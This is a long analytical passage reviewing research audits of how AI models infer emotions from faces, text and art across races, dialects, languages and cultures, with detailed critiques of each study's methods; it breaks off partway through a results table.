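Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, ran photographs of NBA players through two commercial services, Microsoft's Face API and the Chinese company Megvii's Face++. On average, Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as white players, and Face API rated them three times as contemptuous.

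To check whether Black players had smiled less in their photographs, Rhue also compared players who were smiling to the same degree, and the gap remained. *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, Rhue's article for The Conversation, gives the example of Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white. Face++ detected that both men were smiling, but it gave Collison nearly as high a score for anger as for happiness, and a far higher anger score than Hayward. Microsoft's scores were closer, at 93% happy for Collison and 98% for Hayward, with a little contempt for Collison and none for Hayward.

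Microsoft's gap occurred with ambiguous expressions and disappeared as the players' smiles widened. Appearance may have affected the score most when the expression gave the software little information.

Rhue's audit measures whether similar expressions get similar scores. It doesn't measure whether the scores match observers' judgments or the players' feelings, which nobody asked them about. Players with the same smile can still hold their brows differently, but this could explain the gap only if brow position differed by race. The players all worked in the same North American league, so the gap is poor evidence about culture.

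Microsoft later withdrew the feature, announcing in June 2022 that its Face service would no longer infer emotions, or attributes such as gender, age and smiling. New customers lost access immediately and existing customers had until June 2023, with an exception for accessibility tools such as Microsoft's app for blind people. The company said that scientists don't agree on what emotions are, that such inferences may not generalize across regions and demographic groups, and that they raise privacy concerns. These reasons go well beyond a racial gap and are closer to the critics' argument against inferring feelings from faces at all.

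### Race and skin tone in multimodal models

Newer models can take a photograph and a written question together, so auditors can vary one and hold the other constant. In *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2025) gave four open models 2,100 short descriptions of events, such as a friend spreading rumors, and asked them to name the main emotion a person would feel. One version of the question stated the person's race and gender in words. Another came with one of 400 portraits of people with neutral expressions, 100 each of people who described themselves as Asian, Black, Latin or White. A third included both.

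When the question named the person's race, the models answered "anger" 39% more often for Black people than for Asian people in the same events (about 34,300 times versus 24,600). They chose shame most often for Asian people and guilt most often for White people. The differences were smallest when the models had only the portrait, and in between when they had both the portrait and the named race.

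The models could evidently identify race from a portrait, so their lower bias with portraits didn't come from an inability to do so. When the team asked them for each person's race, their answers matched the person's own description 77% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Race mostly didn't change the emotion the models assigned.

Among portraits of Black people, the models chose anger most often for those with the darkest skin and least often for those with the lightest. This result comes from only about 16 portraits per shade for each gender, so a few unusual faces could have affected it.

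Almost all the comparisons between races were statistically significant, but the 39% gap is more informative than the significance tests. The team collected nearly 29 million usable answers, and with so many, even a trivial difference will pass a significance test. In the version without portraits, the team also asked the models each question 50 times and counted every answer separately, which doesn't provide 50 times as much evidence.

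Kamruzzaman and colleagues consider a model fair if its answer stays the same across race, gender and skin tone when these are irrelevant to the event. A model could meet this standard by giving everyone the same wrong emotion. Lee and colleagues (2025) also found differences by race, gender and age, using 540 generated images. A generated person has no culture and feels nothing, so such images can show that a model's performance varies with appearance, but not that it misreads a culture. Written dialect can also signal race, and *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) audits how text models handle African American Vernacular English.

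A model can treat people of different races alike and still adjust to their cultures, but it would have to learn a person's culture from something other than the face. One of the models, LLaVA, relied on the face instead. Given a portrait of an Asian woman and the event of a long separation from her family, it gave the reasonable answer "sadness", but its explanation was that deportation or migration might have separated them, though nothing in the event suggested either.

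### Teeth, mouths and eyebrows

A model can also label a face correctly for a bad reason. In *Reading Smiles*, Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use visible teeth as a shortcut to happiness. They took 3,500 AffectNet images, 500 for each of Ekman's six emotions and 500 neutral, and had one person mark whether the teeth were showing. Teeth were visible in 378 of the 500 happy faces and 112 of the 500 neutral ones.

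The team then had ten multimodal models, and one model trained specifically on facial expressions, choose among the seven labels. The best was OpenAI's GPT-4o, or perhaps the smaller GPT-4o-mini, since the paper names both. On average across the seven categories, it matched the AffectNet label for 56% of faces with visible teeth and 45% of those without. For the model trained on facial expressions, the figures were 46% and 39%.

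Visible teeth may not be the cause, because people often bare their teeth in strong expressions, which could be easier to label for other reasons. The team could have tested this by editing the same photograph to show or hide the teeth.

The team also looked at cases where GPT-4o reported teeth that weren't visible. It called most of these faces happy, including every face labeled "surprise", and its average accuracy across the categories fell to 33%. Its overall accuracy was 61%, higher than the 50% it reached when it correctly reported that no teeth were visible. The 33% and 61% figures can both be right if most of the faces were labeled "happiness". Tsangko and colleagues conclude that the model infers a smile from teeth and happiness from the smile, but it could equally have classified a face as happy first and then reported the teeth that usually go with a happy face.

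GPT-4o also described each face's features and rated its valence, and the team calculated how well the descriptions predicted the ratings. Eyebrows seemed to affect the ratings more than teeth did. When the other features were the same, raised eyebrows went with a rating 0.64 higher on a scale from −1 to 1, visible teeth with a rating only 0.08 higher, and an open mouth with a rating 0.20 lower. Together the features accounted for 72% of the variation in the ratings.

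This shows that the model's descriptions are consistent with its ratings, but not which parts of the image it used. The prompt may have encouraged this consistency, because its sample answer described a happy face with visible teeth, an open mouth and raised eyebrows, and gave it a valence of 0.85. A model that copied this pattern would produce some of the same associations.

The audit measures agreement with AffectNet's annotators and doesn't compare cultures. But inferring happiness from visible teeth would be a particular problem where people smile to mask displeasure, as Friesen's Japanese students did. Testing for this would require people who smiled broadly and said afterwards that they had been unhappy.

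### Japanese and Swedish faces

Freire-Obregón, Santana and colleagues (2025) set out to compare cultures in *Modeling Cultural Bias in Facial Expression Recognition with Adaptive Agents*. They used two collections of posed photographs, one showing 10 Japanese women and the other showing 70 actors photographed at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden. Each of ten simulated agents represented one person from the photographs and had its own small classifier. As the agents moved around a five-by-five grid, each displayed its person's expressions and classified its neighbors' expressions. An agent learned from its own photographs and from any neighbor's photograph that it had classified with high confidence.

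The team scored the agents using F1, which is high only if a classifier finds most examples of an emotion and is usually right when it names that emotion. In a population with five agents from each collection, the average F1 was between 0.70 and 0.75 for faces from an agent's own collection and about 0.50 for faces from the other.

This looks like the in-group advantage found in human observers, but the two collections differ in more than culture. The Japanese photographs have lower resolution and less contrast, and were taken with different lighting and different instructions to the people posing. Freire-Obregón and colleagues acknowledge this and call the collections "operational proxies" for culturally distinct faces. A second European collection, taken with different equipment, would have been a useful control. If agents trained on Swedish photographs had also scored about 0.50 on it,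 culture would probably explain little of the gap.

The team also gradually blurred the images. The paper concludes that the agents with Swedish faces were more resistant to blur, but in its results table, they lost slightly more of their performance than the agents with Japanese faces at the strongest blur (0.46 compared with 0.41).

In this study, an answer is correct if it matches the emotion the person was posing, regardless of what observers saw or what the person felt. A high score would therefore show only that the agents had learned how these particular people pose on request.

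### How much people on one campus disagree

When a Japanese annotator and an American annotator choose different words for a face, culture may not be the reason, because two Americans may disagree just as often. *Chehre* (Azari, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how large that ordinary disagreement is.

The team asked 203 people at a North American university to act out 40 emojis on video, then transferred their movements onto synthetic faces to protect their privacy. Another 1,242 people, also from a North American university, rated the 2,111 videos that remained after checks, with about 30 raters per video. They chose from up to six words taken from participants' descriptions of the emoji, or "none". The raters were a fairly uniform group, with an average age of 20, and 69% were women.

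Agreement on the best word was low, at 0.305 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before attributing a disagreement to culture, an auditor should therefore show that people from different cultures disagree more than people within each culture do.

In July and August 2026, the team tested how often OpenAI's and Google's models chose the word with the highest average human rating for each video. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 43.5% of the videos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra for 42.7%, while four open models scored between 21% and 33%. Random guessing among seven options would score about 14%. The open models often answered "none" when people saw an expression. GPT-5.6-Terra worked from still frames with its reasoning turned off, so it could probably have done better.

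These scores measure agreement with observers, and it is hard to say how bad they are without knowing how often a single student would have picked the group's favorite word. The models did much better when people agreed with each other. In a related test, where the models rated every word, GPT-5.6-Terra's top-rated word was the group's favorite for 59% of the 300 least ambiguous videos and 33% of the 300 most ambiguous.

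*Chehre* also tested whether models could reproduce the range of human answers. A single set of ratings from Gemini came close to those of only 25% of the people who had rated the most ambiguous videos. When the researchers asked Gemini to answer as 25 characters, ranging from very friendly to very unfriendly and from submissive to dominant, 63% of the human answers were close to at least one of Gemini's.

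The characters may have helped because asking for 25 answers gives a model more chances to match someone, rather than because the characters were realistic. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni reached 76% when it simply answered repeatedly with some randomness. To show that a model understands how unfriendly people see faces, the researchers would need to compare its unfriendly character's answers with those of unfriendly raters. They would likewise need to compare a character given a nationality with raters of that nationality.

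### Scoring models against one answer key

Most benchmarks don't reflect this variety and give each clip one correct answer or one fixed set of answers. *MME-Emotion* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses 6,500 video clips from public datasets and keeps their original labels. Its eight tasks include recognizing emotions in laboratory recordings, everyday footage and noisy clips. A model receives a clip and a list of possible labels, reasons step by step and gives an answer.

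GPT-4.1 divides each response into steps, and GPT-4o judges them. The final step earns a point toward the recognition score if it matches the stored label. Each earlier step earns a point toward the reasoning score unless it clearly contradicts what can be seen or heard.

The best of 20 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a recognition score of 39.3%, and the average was 29.4%. GPT-4o had the highest reasoning score, 79.8%, but a recognition score of only 27.8%. Since GPT-4o was also the judge, it may have favored reasoning that resembled its own. Five human experts checked 373 steps and mostly agreed with the judge, which supports the scoring overall but doesn't rule out such a preference.

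A less obvious problem is that the judge relies on another model's description of each clip. That model receives the correct label and searches the audio for features that reflect it. If the label is "fear", it will search for signs of fear, such as a trembling voice. A model being tested that classified the same voice as excited could then lose points because its reasoning conflicted with evidence selected to support the label.

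The recognition score measures agreement with the people who labeled the original datasets. A low score could mean that the model misread the images, that it had no access to the sound, that the annotators disagreed with each other, or that the model gave an answer common in another culture. The lack of sound accounts for some errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro received only the pictures and text, and in one example it missed fear that was clear from the voice.

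The clips come from several languages, but Zhang and colleagues say they don't distinguish between them or analyze performance by language. This could make a culture-blind model look better than one that understands local differences. Suppose half the clips show people from culture A and half from culture B, but annotators from A labeled them all, and people in B would agree with only 60% of the labels on their own clips. A model that always gave A's answer could score 100%. A model that gave each culture's own answer would score 100% on A's clips and 60% on B's, or 80% overall, even though it would be better for users in B.

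Scores can also change when the judging model changes. *MER-R1* (2026) used a Gemini model to judge all the systems it compared because the original version of GPT-4o was no longer accessible. Its scores can fairly be compared with one another, but not with the original scores, which came from a different judge.

### Newer tests

The 20 models in the original MME-Emotion test are now old. *E³mo-Bench* (2026) covers 16 models, including GPT-5.4, and separates the emotion a person expresses from the emotion a viewer feels. The models were better at naming emotion categories than at judging valence, arousal or dominance (how much in control someone seems), and dominance was the hardest for them.

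Developers who replace "angry" with the safer "unpleasant, activated" might get less accurate output, probably because these models were trained more on category names.

Low scores can also come from the way researchers read a model's answers. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that extracting answers from the text a model writes understates its ability, and that changing the method can move models from below to above the level of agreement among experts on fine distinctions between facial emotions. Some of the poor results in earlier audits may therefore reflect the scoring as much as the models. This comparison still uses experts' labels, so it doesn't show whether the models can identify what people felt.

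Some researchers are building datasets around culture instead of race. *Beyond Universality* (2026) introduces GCC-FER, a dataset of moving facial expressions from several cultural groups, and a method for adapting a model to those groups. In a map of how an ordinary model represented the faces, the groups overlapped considerably. The model could have missed cultural differences, or people in the different groups could have been making much the same expressions. Greater separation between the groups wouldn't show which explanation is right, because a model can separate them by skin tone or lighting without reading emotions any better. To show that it reads emotions better, the adapted model would have to be more accurate than the ordinary one at predicting what people in each group say they felt.

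## Audits of models that judge feelings from text and described situations

A language model given a written description of a situation has to predict feelings from the situation rather than from a face. If a manager has given a woman's project to a colleague, for example, the model has to predict how people like her tend to feel about that. Auditors can check its answer by asking people in her country, which is far easier than finding out what a stranger in a photograph felt.

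Basic emotion theorists and constructionists both expect feelings about an event to vary with culture, so a model's failure to predict how Ethiopians feel about one is no evidence for either theory. That failure could still lead the model to give Ethiopian users bad advice. The models in these audits date from 2025 or earlier, so the newest ones may do better.

### Four hundred questions in six countries

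*CULEMO* describes a benchmark of 400 questions about how someone would feel in situations involving tipping, wedding clothes, arranged marriage and other matters on which customs differ. The team wrote the questions in English and had native speakers check machine translations into Amharic, Arabic, German, Hindi and Spanish. At least five people from each of six countries answered every question with joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or "neutral". Each country's majority label was treated as the correct answer for that country.

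The table gives accuracy when the prompt named the country, as in "You live in Ethiopia".

| Country | GPT-4, prompt in English | GPT-4, prompt in the local language | Best score by any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 64% | 65% | 65% |
| United States | 60% | (English) | 65% |
| United Arab Emirates | 55% | 48% | 61% |
| Ethiopia | 54% | 29% | 54% |
| Germany | 51% | 50% | 72% |
| India | 40% | 40% | 41% |

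These scores are hard to interpret because "neutral" is the correct answer to 87% of the German questions, 58% of the Emirati ones and 50.5% of the American ones. A program that always answered "neutral" would beat every model on the German questions and would beat GPT-4 on the Emirati ones in either language. Ministral-8B, a small model, got the best German score, possibly just because it answered "neutral" more often than the others.

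The German labels are doubtful. Most German annotators chose "neutral" for how people would feel on being accepted to study medicine, or on learning that their parents had arranged a marriage without asking them. GPT-4 answered "joy" and "anger", which seem more likely. The annotators may have been hurrying or used "neutral" to mean that a question didn't apply to them. The team found most annotators through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but recruited Ethiopians locally, so some of the differences between countries could come from who answered.

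The comparison between prompt languages is more useful because the questions and correct answers stay the same. GPT-4 matched Ethiopians' answers 54% of the time in English and 29% in Amharic, so it must have contained more information about Ethiopian feelings than it could use in Amharic. Ministral-8B fell from 61% in English to 6% in Arabic, well below the 17% expected from guessing. Wrong information about Emirati feelings wouldn't lower the score that far, so the model probably failed to give usable answers in Arabic.

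The paper also concludes that naming the country is crucial. It reports that doing so raised GPT-4's accuracy in Hindi by 21 points, but its tables show 40% accuracy with the country named and 41% without. In English, naming the country raised accuracy by zero to six points, depending on the country.

GPT-4's accuracy in Hindi was 62% when it only had to judge whether a feeling was positive, negative or neutral. Scores should be higher on this easier task, since confusing anger with guilt no longer counts as a mistake. Still, a developer who only needs to know whether Indian users would be displeased could rely on GPT-4 somewhat more than one who needs to know which negative emotion they would feel.

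### Situations chosen because models' answers differed

*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEDAR, a test that consists only of situations likely to cause different feelings in different cultures. In one, you finish urgent work early and secretly play games at your desk. Speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Spanish and Swahili mostly said they would feel amused, while Japanese speakers said they would feel embarrassed.

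To find such situations, the team had GPT-4.5 turn statements about customs and everyday life into about 42,000 short stories. GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then predicted the emotion in each story in all seven languages. The team discarded stories on which the three models didn't agree within a language, and those with the same majority prediction in every language. It then grouped the remaining 7,000 or so stories by similarity and kept those whose predictions varied most in valence and arousal.

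This left 1,166 stories, plus 400 items that combine an image with a short text. At least five native speakers of each language labeled every item, choosing from 14 emotions.

CEDAR scores therefore don't estimate how often a model is right about feelings in general. Suppose cultures differ on one situation in ten, and a model judges 45% of those and 90% of the rest correctly. It would score 45% on a test like CEDAR but judge about 86% of all situations correctly.

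The selection also depended on where models predicted cultural differences, which may not be where people differ. If a clumsy translation led the models to predict fear in Swahili and relief in every other language, the story could enter the test even though everyone would feel relieved. A story that people in different cultures react to differently would be left out if the models predicted the same emotion in every language. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also among the models tested, and their role in assembling the test could have raised or lowered their results relative to the other 15 models.

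Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy, at 47% on the stories and 41% on the items with images. The next table compares its accuracy on the stories with that of GPT-4o and of a program that always gives the most common label in each language.

| Language | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58% | 54% | 23% |
| Spanish | 53% | 45% | 22% |
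| Arabic | 51% | 47% | 22% |
| Hindi | 51% | 47% | 17% |
| Swahili | 46% | 50% | 18% |
| Chinese | 43% | 40% | 21% |
| Japanese | 36% | 43% | 28% |

Both models scored well above this baseline in most languages, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely beat it in Japanese, with 30%. On items with images, always answering "contentment" would score 28% on average, slightly more than the weakest model. GPT-4o did better in Swahili than in Spanish, which is surprising if a model's accuracy in a language depends mainly on how much text in that language it was trained on.

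Low scores would mean little if native speakers also disagreed on the answers, so the team had two more native speakers of each language label 100 stories and 70 items with images. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement with the stored labels ranged from 0.79 to 0.93 for stories and from 0.69 to 0.77 for items with images. For stories, it was 0.88 in both Japanese and English, so disagreement among annotators is unlikely to explain why models did so much worse in Japanese.

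Those figures may be somewhat too favorable, because about 79% of the stories also had a minority label that the team considered valid. When the team accepted either of the two most common labels, GPT-4o's F1 score was still higher in English (0.76) than in Japanese (0.59).

### Too much excitement, too little embarrassment

Dai and colleagues found that models predicted high-arousal emotions too often. On the items with images, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "amusement" three times as often as native speakers, and "contentment" about 60% as often. On the stories, GPT-4o tended to predict pleasant high-arousal emotions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 unpleasant ones.

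Some of this apparent bias comes from the list of options. The team classified half of the 14 emotions as high in arousal, but native speakers chose those for only 34% of the items. Random guessing would pick them 50% of the time, so a model that guessed a lot would look biased even if it had no tendency to favor high-arousal emotions. Guessing doesn't explain everything, however, because it would produce "amusement" only about 1.6 times as often as native speakers did, and the observed rate was three times theirs.

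The team's classification is also debatable, since it counts desire and awe as low in arousal and surprise as pleasant.

In Japanese, the models' most obvious error was predicting too little embarrassment. Japanese speakers chose it for 28% of the stories, twice as often as English speakers. They may feel embarrassed in more of these situations, but they may also have chosen it more often because the Japanese option, *hazukashisa*, can mean shame or shyness too. If so, a model could identify their feelings correctly and still score lower because it treated the word as a translation of "embarrassment".

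The team also varied the prompt language for two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL-8B. Gemma's accuracy on the Japanese items with images was 30% with Japanese prompts, 44% with English and 39% with Arabic. Dai and colleagues suggest that a Japanese prompt may bring out stereotypes about Japan, but they didn't test this.

Weak Japanese can't easily explain the result either, unless Gemma is much better at Arabic. The prompt contains the list of 14 emotions, so changing the prompt's language also changes the words the model chooses between. The team could have tested whether that matters by keeping the instructions in Japanese and listing the emotions in English. They also tested only two models, so it is hard to say how common the problem is.

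### Events that happened to the writer

The annotators in these two benchmarks mostly had to imagine how they would feel. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) instead used events that people had lived through. They came from ISEAR, an international survey in which nearly 3,000 students described times when they had felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt. A model's answer can therefore be checked against the emotion the writer reported, which was not possible in any of the face audits.

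Turdubaeva and Lee took 50 events per emotion from each of 15 countries, 5,250 in total. They asked six models what emotion a person would feel during each event, such as a serious argument with someone dear. Every model answered each question 15 times, once as a person from each country.

Guessing would have been right 14% of the time. GPT-4o was right 74% of the time and Mistral 63%. The scores differed greatly between emotions:

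- Joy was nearly solved, with F1 scores above 0.93 for every model. It was also the only pleasant emotion on the list, so a model could identify it from valence alone.
- Fear came next.
- Shame and guilt rarely exceeded 0.65, and models often confused them with each other.
- Disgust was the hardest, at 0.37 to 0.65. Models often mistook it for anger, and anger for disgust.

Models also labeled many angry, disgusted or ashamed people as sad. Disgust had the lowest scores of all, even though it is one of Ekman's six emotions, so the scores don't divide cleanly between those six and emotions that depend more on social rules, such as shame.

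The country where an event took place affected accuracy much more than the nationality a model was playing. GPT-4o's average accuracy was 62% on events from China, 69% on those from Zambia and Sweden, 73% on those from the United States, 78% on those from India, and 80% on those from Austria and Malawi. Turdubaeva and Lee emphasize that events from China and Zambia were hard for every persona, and suggest that models need more data from underrepresented countries. A lack of data can't be the whole explanation, because models have surely seen far more text from Sweden than from Malawi.

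GPT-4o's average accuracy was between 72% and 75% whichever nationality it role-played. Matching that nationality to the writer's raised accuracy by five points for China, but by only about 0.2 points on average across the 15 countries.

Chinese events could be hard for models for several reasons. Chinese students in the survey may have felt ashamed or disgusted in situations that models associate with other emotions. Or translation may have caused the difficulty, since Turdubaeva and Lee used English versions of both the events and the emotion words. A student who wrote about a Chinese word for shame may have meant something closer to guilt, and a translator may have lost the detail that showed this. Students in some countries may also have written shorter or vaguer answers.

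Asking Chinese readers to do the same task would help separate these explanations. If they could identify the emotions from the original Chinese but not from the English, translation would be the likely cause. If they could identify them from both, the models would probably be missing something that Chinese readers know.

The ISEAR survey dates from the 1990s, and what embarrasses a Chinese student may have changed since then. Because the dataset is public and well known, the models may also have seen some of its events and their labels during training, which would raise their scores without making them better at judging new events.

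### A default that doesn't match white Americans

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found that models got white Americans wrong too, which counts against the common explanation that errors like these come from treating everyone as if they were American. The two benchmarks give that explanation some support, since models did better on American questions than on Indian ones, and better in English than in Japanese.

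The human data came from an earlier study of 598 adults: 198 European Americans, 197 Mexicans and 203 Chileans. Participants imagined telling friends and family about four events, such as doing badly on a test or hearing good news about a relative. They then rated how strongly they would express each of 12 emotions on a scale from 1 to 6.

The researchers distinguished "engaging" emotions, such as friendliness and guilt, which strengthen people's ties to others, from "disengaging" emotions, such as pride and anger, which express a person's independence. Latin Americans said they would express engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and European Americans said the opposite.

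Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave the same survey to six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, and asked each question 190 times. All six predicted that both Latin Americans and European Americans would express engaging emotions more strongly. This was correct only for Latin Americans, and possibly by luck, since the models predicted the same pattern for both groups.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that developers train models to be agreeable, and that the models then attribute the same warmth to the people they imitate. This is believable but untested. Researchers could check it by comparing each model with a version from before that training.

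Language is unlikely to explain this result, because the European American questions were in English and used the original study's wording. The result also doesn't depend on whether Mexicans and Americans use a six-point scale differently, because it compares two sets of ratings within one group. It mostly held when the team instead asked models which of two emotions a European American would express more strongly. Five of the six models still favored engaging emotions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash chose them 45% of the time.

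The paper's text and appendix count guilt as engaging and anger as disengaging, which is the usual classification, but one table reverses them. The mistake is probably confined to the table, because the team reports that its method reproduced the original findings when applied to the human data. If the analysis had used the table's version, the results for negative emotions would be unreliable.

The survey measured how strongly people think they would express emotions, which may differ from what they do or feel. It is evidence more of display rules than of emotional experience. The European Americans were also older, averaging 37 years compared with 26 for the Mexicans and 24 for the Chileans, although the original researchers found that age made no systematic difference.

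The models originally answered in Spanish when playing Mexicans and Chileans. Switching to English made their answers more like people's, and the team concludes that the models can access their knowledge of Latin American culture more easily in English. A simpler possibility is that the models tend to give lower ratings in Spanish than in English, which would make simulated Mexicans seem less expressive than simulated Americans until both answered in the same language. That could explain why the improvement was mainly on two findings that compare Latin Americans with European Americans, such as which group is more expressive overall.

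Models also gave much less varied answers than people. The team calculated how many of the six ratings each group effectively used, on a measure that would be 6 if every rating were equally common. For European Americans the figure was 4.9 among people and 2.8 among models. Raising the randomness setting had little effect on variety for most models and didn't reliably make their answers more accurate. A company that replaced survey participants with such a model would therefore underestimate how much Americans differ from one another.

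People can also have several feelings at once, which tests with a single correct answer can't capture. Someone who gets a promotion that a friend wanted may be both pleased and guilty. *Analyzing Cultural Representations of Emotions in LLMs through Mixed Emotion Survey* (Dudy, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) compared models' answers about mixed emotions with known differences between Americans and Japanese people. The answers only partly matched those differences, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite this finding as consistent with their own results.

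### False anger in Los Angeles tweets

Models can also misjudge people who live in the same city and speak the same language. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* tested whether emotion models misread African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. In "They be the real troublemakers", for example, "be" means "habitually are". Among African Americans, "You're a fool" is often friendly teasing, but a white reader may take it as an insult.

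The test is more relevant to culture than the audits that compared faces by race because it measured whether a model interpreted a message as members of the writer's community would.

The team scored 2.7 million tweets posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014 for how many features of the dialect each contained, then sampled 875, about half of them rich in the dialect. Only African American annotators who spoke the dialect determined the correct labels for the dialect-rich tweets. The full group of 12 annotators, most of whom didn't speak it, labeled the rest.

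The most important measure was the false positive rate for anger, or how often a model detected anger in tweets that the annotators didn't consider angry. For SpanEmo, a popular model in research on social media, the rate was 25% for tweets with little or no dialect and 60% for tweets rich in it. GPT-4o-mini made far fewer mistakes overall, but its rate was 2.8 times as high on the dialect-rich tweets. It also missed joy in those tweets four times as often.

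Only three people labeled the dialect-rich tweets. About a quarter of the tweets had one annotator, and the rest had two. Differences between the two groups of annotators could therefore affect the comparison. But the result is more convincing because the African American annotators generally found more anger than the others, which should have made a model's "anger" answers more likely to match their labels.

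Swearing is a bigger complication because the dialect score counts two features that involve profanity or slurs, including use of the n-word. Tweets with high scores will therefore tend to contain more strong language. These features influenced the models and the annotators who didn't speak the dialect more than they influenced the African American annotators. A model that treats every swear word as a sign of anger would produce much of the same gap even if the dialect's grammar had no effect on it.

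The team could have tested this by comparing tweets with equal amounts of swearing, or by rewriting the same message with and without the dialect. But the effect on the people being misread is similar either way. A company that used SpanEmo to measure customers' moods would conclude that many Black customers were angry when they were joking.

The team also tested Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini trained further on community histories and other texts from underrepresented groups. Its false positive rate for anger was still 2.6 times as high on dialect-rich tweets, slightly below GPT-4o-mini's ratio of 2.8.

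In the full set of tweets, models predicted more anger in neighborhoods with more African American residents (a correlation of 0.27). This is weaker evidence of error, because nobody labeled those tweets and we don't know how angry the writers were.

### Language, translation, stereotypes or norms

At least four problems can cause a model to misjudge how people in another culture feel. It may perform poorly in their language. Someone may have mistranslated the situation or the emotion words. The model may be applying a stereotype, or it may lack information about which feelings are normal there. Developers would need a different remedy for each problem, such as more text in the language, better translations, or labels from local people.

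Each audit can separate only some of these explanations.

| Finding | What the design makes unlikely | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 matches Ethiopians' answers much less often in Amharic than in English | Ignorance of Ethiopian norms as the cause of the drop | Weak Amharic, or a poor translation |
| GPT-4 matches Indians' answers only 40% of the time, even in English | Weak Hindi | Norms, stereotypes or unreliable labels |
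| GPT-4o does worst on events from China | Weak Chinese, since everything was in English | Translation, norms or vague descriptions |
| All six models misjudge European Americans' social emotions | Weak English or translation | Norms, stereotypes or a habit of agreeableness |
| Models find false anger in African American Vernacular English | Translation | Weak knowledge of the dialect, stereotypes, or treating swearing as anger |

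Better language skills would clearly help in some cases, such as GPT-4 in Amharic, but they wouldn't be enough. *ArtECulture* (2026), a test about emotional reactions to art, also found that prompt language didn't fully explain the differences between cultures.

English prompts often did better than prompts in the local language, as Havaldar and colleagues had found for Chinese and Japanese. But GPT-4 did about equally well in Spanish and English on the Mexican questions, and the language of the emotion list may explain part of English's advantage in CEDAR, so these results don't show that developers should always prompt in English.

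Models had trouble with shame, guilt and embarrassment in both CEDAR and the study of students' own experiences. The students' events were all in English, so weak skills in other languages can't be the only cause. These emotions depend on what other people expect of you, and short descriptions often leave that out. Models might do better with more detail about who was present and what those people knew, and constructionists would also recommend adding it.

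Stereotypes are the hardest to identify, because accuracy alone doesn't reveal them. GPT-4o was almost equally accurate whichever nationality it played, but its answers could still have changed, with new mistakes replacing old ones. Turdubaeva and Lee report that models chose shame more often when playing a Chinese person. Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues studied such shifts directly in *From Anger to Joy*, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that a national persona can change which emotion a model predicts.

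A shift like this is a stereotype only if it is larger than the real difference between people. Suppose 40% of Japanese people and 20% of Americans would feel ashamed in some situation. A model with no information about either country might answer "shame" 30% of the time for both, while one that relied on a stereotype might do so 90% of the time for Japanese people and 5% for Americans.

Auditors who used only majority labels would miss the real difference, because most people in both countries would feel something other than shame.

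## Whether telling the model the culture repairs the errors

When the same input means different things in different cultures (concept shift), a model that isn't told the culture will be wrong about some people, however much data it learns from. The obvious remedy is to tell the model each person's culture or language community (a culture-conditioned model). *ArtECulture* (August 2026) is the best test of this so far, because it uses labels from speakers of three languages for the same pictures and tries two ways of teaching models the differences.

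The pictures are artworks, labeled with the emotions they evoke in viewers. Both theories predict that these emotions, like reactions to events, vary with culture, so the benchmark can test whether telling the model the culture helps, but not which theory is right. Success with artworks also wouldn't show that naming the culture helps with faces.

### Three groups looking at the same art

The team collected 6,792 artworks, 44% of them non-Western, and 92,062 labels from native speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic. Each viewer chose one of nine options, such as contentment, awe, sadness or "other", and wrote a short explanation. One picture shows a person alone, watching the moon. Chinese speakers mostly found it sad because the person seemed lonely, while English and Arabic speakers mostly felt contentment.

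The majority label in each group counted as the correct answer for that group. All three groups had the same label for 924 artworks (13.6%), exactly two groups agreed on 4,487 (66.1%), and all three differed on 1,381 (20.3%). On average, a pair of groups agreed on about 36% of artworks. The published agreement score of 0.088 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 29%.

Culture probably doesn't explain all of this disagreement. Within each group, viewers' agreement was only about 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Each group gave an average of 4.5 labels per artwork, so asking a few other people could easily have changed the majority. A second sample of English speakers would have shown how often two groups from the same culture disagree.

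However, the team dropped every artwork that lacked a majority emotion in any of the three groups. Most of the artworks came from an older collection, ArtELingo, in which only 43% of images had a majority emotion among English speakers and 40% among Arabic speakers. The benchmark therefore leaves out the pictures that speakers of the same language disagree about most, which makes each culture look more uniform than it is.

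### The ceiling for a culture-blind model

A culture-blind model gives one answer per artwork. At best, that answer is right for all three groups when they agree, for two groups when two agree, and for one group when they all differ. The paper doesn't calculate the resulting ceiling, but its counts are enough to do so, giving each group equal weight:

(924 × 3 + 4,487 × 2 + 1,381 × 1) ÷ (3 × 6,792) = 64.4%

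This is the ceiling for the full collection, but the models' scores come from a test split of about 680 artworks. The ceiling for a random tenth of the collection would usually be within about 1.5 points of 64.4%.

The team tested 16 models. Each prompt named the group whose reaction the model had to predict and was written in that group's language. The table gives the accuracy of the best model without extra training, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the best fine-tuned model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B.

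| Model and method | English | Chinese | Arabic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, told the culture | 59.2% | 50.8% | 39.6% | 49.9% |
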